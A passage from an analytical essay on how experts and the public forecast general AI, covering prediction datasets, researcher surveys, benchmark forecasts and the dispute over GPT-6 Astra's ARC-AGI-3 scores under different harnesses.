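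Experts and non-experts both favoured dates 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent). Armstrong and Sotala suggested that such a date lets forecasters work on something that seems important without much risk of being proved wrong during their careers. They also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

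They had expected experts to do badly at predicting when general AI would arrive. People develop good judgment when they quickly find out whether they were right, as chess players do, but someone who predicts general AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. This argument is sound regardless of the data, and it also applies to people who expect general AI to take a century.

The comparison between experts and non-experts, however, rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or somebody else's report of what experts thought. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a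 non-expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, a prominent AI theorist, was among the non-experts, while Darrach, the Life journalist, was among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. People working specifically on general AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. The samples are small, but the groups seem to differ. This fits the idea that optimists choose to work on general AI, although working on it might also make people optimistic.

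The collection is also a poor sample of what people thought. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of its 65 predictions by individuals came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (who contributed only five), a circle of futurists who met online in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong also reduced each group of experts to its median, so Michie's poll of 67 people counted the same as a single magazine article.

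In another comparison, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet column, Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed clustered about as many years ahead as the rest. They concluded that newer forecasts might have the same biases. But a prediction can fail only after its date has passed. Someone who said in 1965 that AI would take a century could not appear among the failures of 2012, however wrong he was. A collection of failed forecasts will therefore consist mostly of short ones, even if the people who expected a long wait were just as mistaken.

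## What public and expert estimates of general AI show

Surveys avoid one defect of Armstrong and Sotala's collection because many people answer the same question at once, including those who expect a long wait and would never have published a forecast. But surveys still don't measure either effect directly, because the date a person gives for general AI depends on all three quantities in the forecast formula. A late date can come from a low opinion of today's machines, a demanding definition or an expectation of slow progress.

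### When researchers expect general AI

The longest-running survey of this kind began in 2016 and covers researchers who publish in leading AI venues. AI Impacts published the results of its newest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and got 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew on.

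Taken together, the respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the year was 2098. The 56-year gap is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was wider a year earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

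This makes it hard to find either error in the dates. Readers of the same survey might think that researchers gave machines too much credit if they saw only 2042, or too little if they saw only 2098. The wording also affected the dates far more than anything researchers learned between rounds, since the largest change from one round to the next was 12 years.

Reporting a single year also hides how unsure the respondents are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a range instead. In its example, full automation has a 20 per cent chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

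The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who made accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. In a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it defined general AI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

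The experts' median date of 2050 makes general AI sound nearer than they think it is, because it applies only if general AI arrives this century. They give that an 80 per cent chance, so their overall chance of arrival by 2050 is half of that, or 40 per cent. On the same condition, they put the chance of arrival by 2065 at 75 per cent, which is 60 per cent overall, so their overall chance reaches 50 per cent somewhere around 2057.

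The Institute also asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system exists, not when one would exist. Panellists who expect their colleagues to withhold credit no matter what machines do should therefore give a late date, or a low chance that the panel will ever agree. So the answers combine forecasts of the technology with forecasts of the AI effect.

A much smaller survey had very different results. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Of these, 22.3 per cent said that general AI already exists and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The survey defined general AI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not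 trained for. The sample is too small and too loosely selected to represent the field.

| Survey | Asked | Respondents | What counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandkühler and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task; every occupation | 50% chance by 2047; by 2116 |
| AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports it | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Every task; every occupation | 50% chance by 2042; by 2098 |
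| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Panel of experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations, at limited cost | 80% chance before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Cybernews, as Playtech reports it | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | A wide range of tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists |

Researchers who say general AI exists and those who expect it after 2050 may agree about what current machines can do but define general AI differently. A system could match a well-trained person on most tasks and still fall far short of the best tenth of professionals in every office occupation. Experts also disagree widely when they answer the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Institute's experts were asked in 2025 whether AI would solve one of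 the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

### Forecasts checked against results

Forecasts of test scores are more useful here, because one can check them within months. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard category of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

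A reader pointed out in a comment below the report that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous four leaders had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so the new model added two. With so few problems, luck also matters. A system that solves 14 per cent of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and a lucky result is more likely when many systems take the test. The experts did underestimate the result, but three problems are weak evidence of how far they underestimated the underlying ability.

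The Institute's 2026 wave included another checkable forecast. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a system completes 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task takes a human. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and was close to the other two.

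The same people also forecast when a system would manage eight-hour tasks. The experts' prediction for December implies that task length doubles about every seven months. At that rate it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median forecast was 2030. The public's prediction implies a slightly slower rate, which would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but their median forecast was 2037. Superforecasters, who said 2028, gave the two forecasts most consistent with each other. Most respondents evidently expected the trend to slow a great deal. It is reasonable to expect some slowing, and the medians on the two questions may come from different people.

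The AI effect is one possible explanation for these misses, but there are at least three others. Experts may have expected too little of machines because they gave them too little credit for what they could already do. But they may also have lowered their estimates because they knew that a past trend may stop. Some may not have followed the past few months and so started from an old level, which matters when results change so quickly. AI Impacts' respondents, for example, answered 21 months before the results were made public. Finally, a demanding definition of general AI leads to a later forecast date even if nobody has underrated a machine.

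A forecast of a low score is therefore weak evidence of the AI effect, since people would be about as likely to make one without the effect. Nobody can refuse to count GPT-5.2's five solutions, since a program either solves a problem or does not. The AI effect begins when somebody decides that those problems never took much intelligence. To detect it, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a result, and none of these surveys did so.

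Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two tests of research and mathematics and fairly close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a computer security test. Some respondents who explained their answers had cited the test's supposed difficulty instead of extending the existing trend, an ordinary forecasting mistake that people could also make about subjects other than AI.

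### Whether lay people and experts have changed places

Experts tend to predict more progress than the public, the opposite of what one would expect if experts were still the ones who gave machines too little credit. Across the Institute's questions, according to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of forecasts. The median public forecast was that generative AI would assist 10 per cent of American working hours in 2030, compared with 18 per cent for the experts. Where results are available, the public's forecasts have usually been less accurate.

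In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The public was slightly more willing than the researchers to credit the AI of the day with experience. Its median estimate for the end of 2024, then only months away, was 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent among researchers. The public was slightly less willing to credit future AI with experience, giving a median estimate of 60 per cent for 2100, compared with 70 per cent among researchers.

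Five per cent is a small share of the public, but an earlier study found a larger one. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, reported that about two thirds of 300 Americans attributed at least some possibility of experience to ChatGPT, and that people who used it more attributed more. The two thirds could include people who were 98 per cent sure that the program feels nothing. The link with use is more interesting because it suggests that familiarity does not remove the ELIZA effect, though it could also mean that people who sense a mind in ChatGPT enjoy using it more.

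Polls about the dangers of AI don't measure what people think machines can do, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Someone can believe that and still think today's chatbots understand nothing. Someone can also expect AI to do harm because it is incompetent. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to benefit the United States over 20 years. These answers reflect people's hopes for AI more than how much intelligence they attribute to it.

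If the old account of lay people and experts was ever right, the two groups have therefore switched positions on how competent machines are, but apparently not on whether machines feel. The comparison over time is loose because none of these surveys repeats the 1972 Canadian survey's question about whether computers think as humans do.

"Experts" have also become harder to treat as one group. The median expert on the Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Superforecasters are in an unusual position because AI may soon do their job. In February 2026 the Institute reported their views on when AI would match them at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for those views.

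### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

In one recent dispute, people agreed on a machine's results but disagreed about how much credit it deserved. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The same day, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of tests descended from Chollet's puzzles, published Astra's results on the newest of them, ARC-AGI-3. This test puts a program into a small game it has never seen and gives it no instructions. The program has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach that goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the games.

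ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses (software that connects a model to a test). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and the run cost about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9 per cent and the run cost about $7,000 less.

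The argument about harnesses had begun in July. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent in ARC Prize's official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the low score had puzzled it, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. The company enabled two settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarized old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

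TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that, with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The set-up clearly mattered more than the effort. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no knowledge of how to play the games. It lets Astra keep its own reasoning between moves, and a person who had to forget everything but a few notes after each move would also play worse. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the new model.

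TNW makes a stronger case about the most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8. Those scores came from different harnesses, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage printed them together. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, which is still a very large improvement.

Most claims about Astra concern performance, method or definition, and each kind needs different evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* makes a performance claim, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is true only with the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that people might look back on this model as the moment general AI was created. That claim depends on definition, so no ARC-AGI-3 score could establish it without an agreement about what general AI is.

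OpenAI's Charter already defined general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company did not formally claim that GPT-6 Astra met this definition (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). On tests closer to paid work, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent at automating workflows with several steps. By late October OpenAI had still reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026), so the Charter's definition remained largely untested.

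ARC Prize refused to treat the result as proof of general AI, because its games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the outside world. It appears to have said the same when it launched the test, judging by the statement that Live Science quotes, so it does not seem to have raised its standard after a machine passed, as in the AI effect. It also did not play down Astra's performance. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had ever tested and a "meaningful step change".

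On the same day, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said the result did not prove general AI. He wanted to know how robust the ability was, and suspected that Astra would have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. Later tests can check this prediction about performance, but only if someone specifies how many problems count as "loads".

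In its notes, Astra wrote a compact symbolic description of each game, such as the current level and what each control did. Marcus had argued for years that AI needed symbolic models of the world, and he found this "extraordinarily vindicating". Learning something about how the program worked raised his opinion of it, whereas Weizenbaum's observer thought less of a program once it was explained. Marcus is not neutral, though, about evidence that he was right. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how Astra worked, which made him less confident about what it could and could not do. That lack of information is a reason to leave a judgment open, which neither the ELIZA effect nor the AI effect requires.

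A broader version of the argument predates Astra. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived. They held that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. Much of this is hard to deny, since no person is perfect or masters everything. No individual would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition either, because nobody is among the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and engineers at once.

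Chollet's definition suggests a reply, since a system that does many things well after enormous training may not learn new ones as efficiently as a person does. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure roughly this efficiency, so Astra's result supports the four writers, although Marcus's question about robustness counts against them until somebody answers it. Both sides can accept every score published so far. They still disagree mainly about which human limitations a machine may share and still count as generally intelligent.

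### Why no single result need settle the matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before general AI would make it socially acceptable for everyone to agree that it was close. He relied on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the people who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought advances in AI would be more like the smoke, and people who reacted to them would risk looking foolish.

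Observers can reason correctly from the same result and still disagree, even without any fear of embarrassment. Suppose Anna and Ben each put the probability that a new system is generally intelligent at 0.3. Anna thinks a score like Astra's is six times as likely from a generally intelligent system as from any other, so she should raise her estimate to 0.72. Ben thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely, because he can imagine many narrow systems doing well at such games, so he should raise his to only 0.34.

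Repeated successes would eventually move Ben as well, and his estimate would pass 0.5 after five independent results of the same strength. But if his ratio were exactly 1, no number of successes would change his estimate, and he would be the critic whom no machine could satisfy. The calculation supports Yudkowsky's claim about single events more than it supports the idea that agreement cannot come until the end.

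In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, criticized the argument. She thought a fire alarm was the wrong model for public discussion of AI, since people often act on a danger as evidence accumulates, without waiting for one signal that makes action respectable. Her organization's surveys of researchers offer some support for this view. The date by which they gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task moved by two years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 12 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys. Nobody can prove that it caused the change, but the change shows that researchers' opinion can move quickly. Researchers still disagreed with one another in 2023, and most still expected a wait of decades.

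Opinion has continued to change at very different speeds. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The Institute's panel rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale in 2025 and again nine months later, in 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

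### What would reduce both errors

A standard is harder to change if people name it before a machine takes the test. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of prominent researchers for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. At first, nobody answered. To answer such a question, a sceptic has to give a future success some weight, and an enthusiast has to say what failure would count against the machine. But a criterion fixed in advance can still be a bad one, as chess was, and once it is public, developers can train their systems to meet it. It can also be too vague to apply. OpenAI's Charter had fixed its definition of AGI years before Astra, and people could still argue over what "most economically valuable work" covers.

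Identical test conditions would have prevented the misleading comparison between 99.9 and 7.8 per cent, but they do not guarantee a fair result, because the same conditions may suit one machine better than another. For example, a harness that discards a model's reasoning handicaps models that depend on it, even if every model is tested with the same harness. Publishing results under both kinds of condition, as ARC Prize did for Astra, shows readers how much of a score depends on the set-up, though many will remember only the higher number.

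Using a simple program as a baseline shows how likely a machine is to pass a test without the ability being tested, a likelihood that the user in the earlier worked example misjudged. In a 2025 version of Turing's test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took ELIZA for the human 23 per cent of the time and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, 21 per cent. A score of that size is weak evidence of understanding, because ELIZA achieved it too. However, the baseline rules out only one simple method. A machine that easily beats ELIZA may be using another method that involves no more understanding than ELIZA's did.

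Blinded judges, like those who rated MYCIN's prescriptions, cannot mark an answer down because a computer wrote it, or up because they find computers impressive, though they may still recognize a chatbot from its style. Blinding also hides how the answer was produced, so it suits questions about competence much better than questions about understanding. It cannot help determine whether a machine feels anything, since no answer that judges could rate would settle that.

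People who think the method matters can learn how a program works, then design a new task on which that method should fail but anyone with the real ability should succeed. Typing "your foot itches" to ELIZA was a test of this kind. Passing such a test earns a program some credit even from people who know how it works, and failing is a better reason to give it less credit than the fact that someone can explain it. Failures still need careful interpretation, as the dispute over shuffled alphabets showed. Such a test will be difficult to design for Astra while so little is known about its method. Marcus could suspect that Astra would do badly on open-ended work, but he could not say which tasks its method should make difficult.
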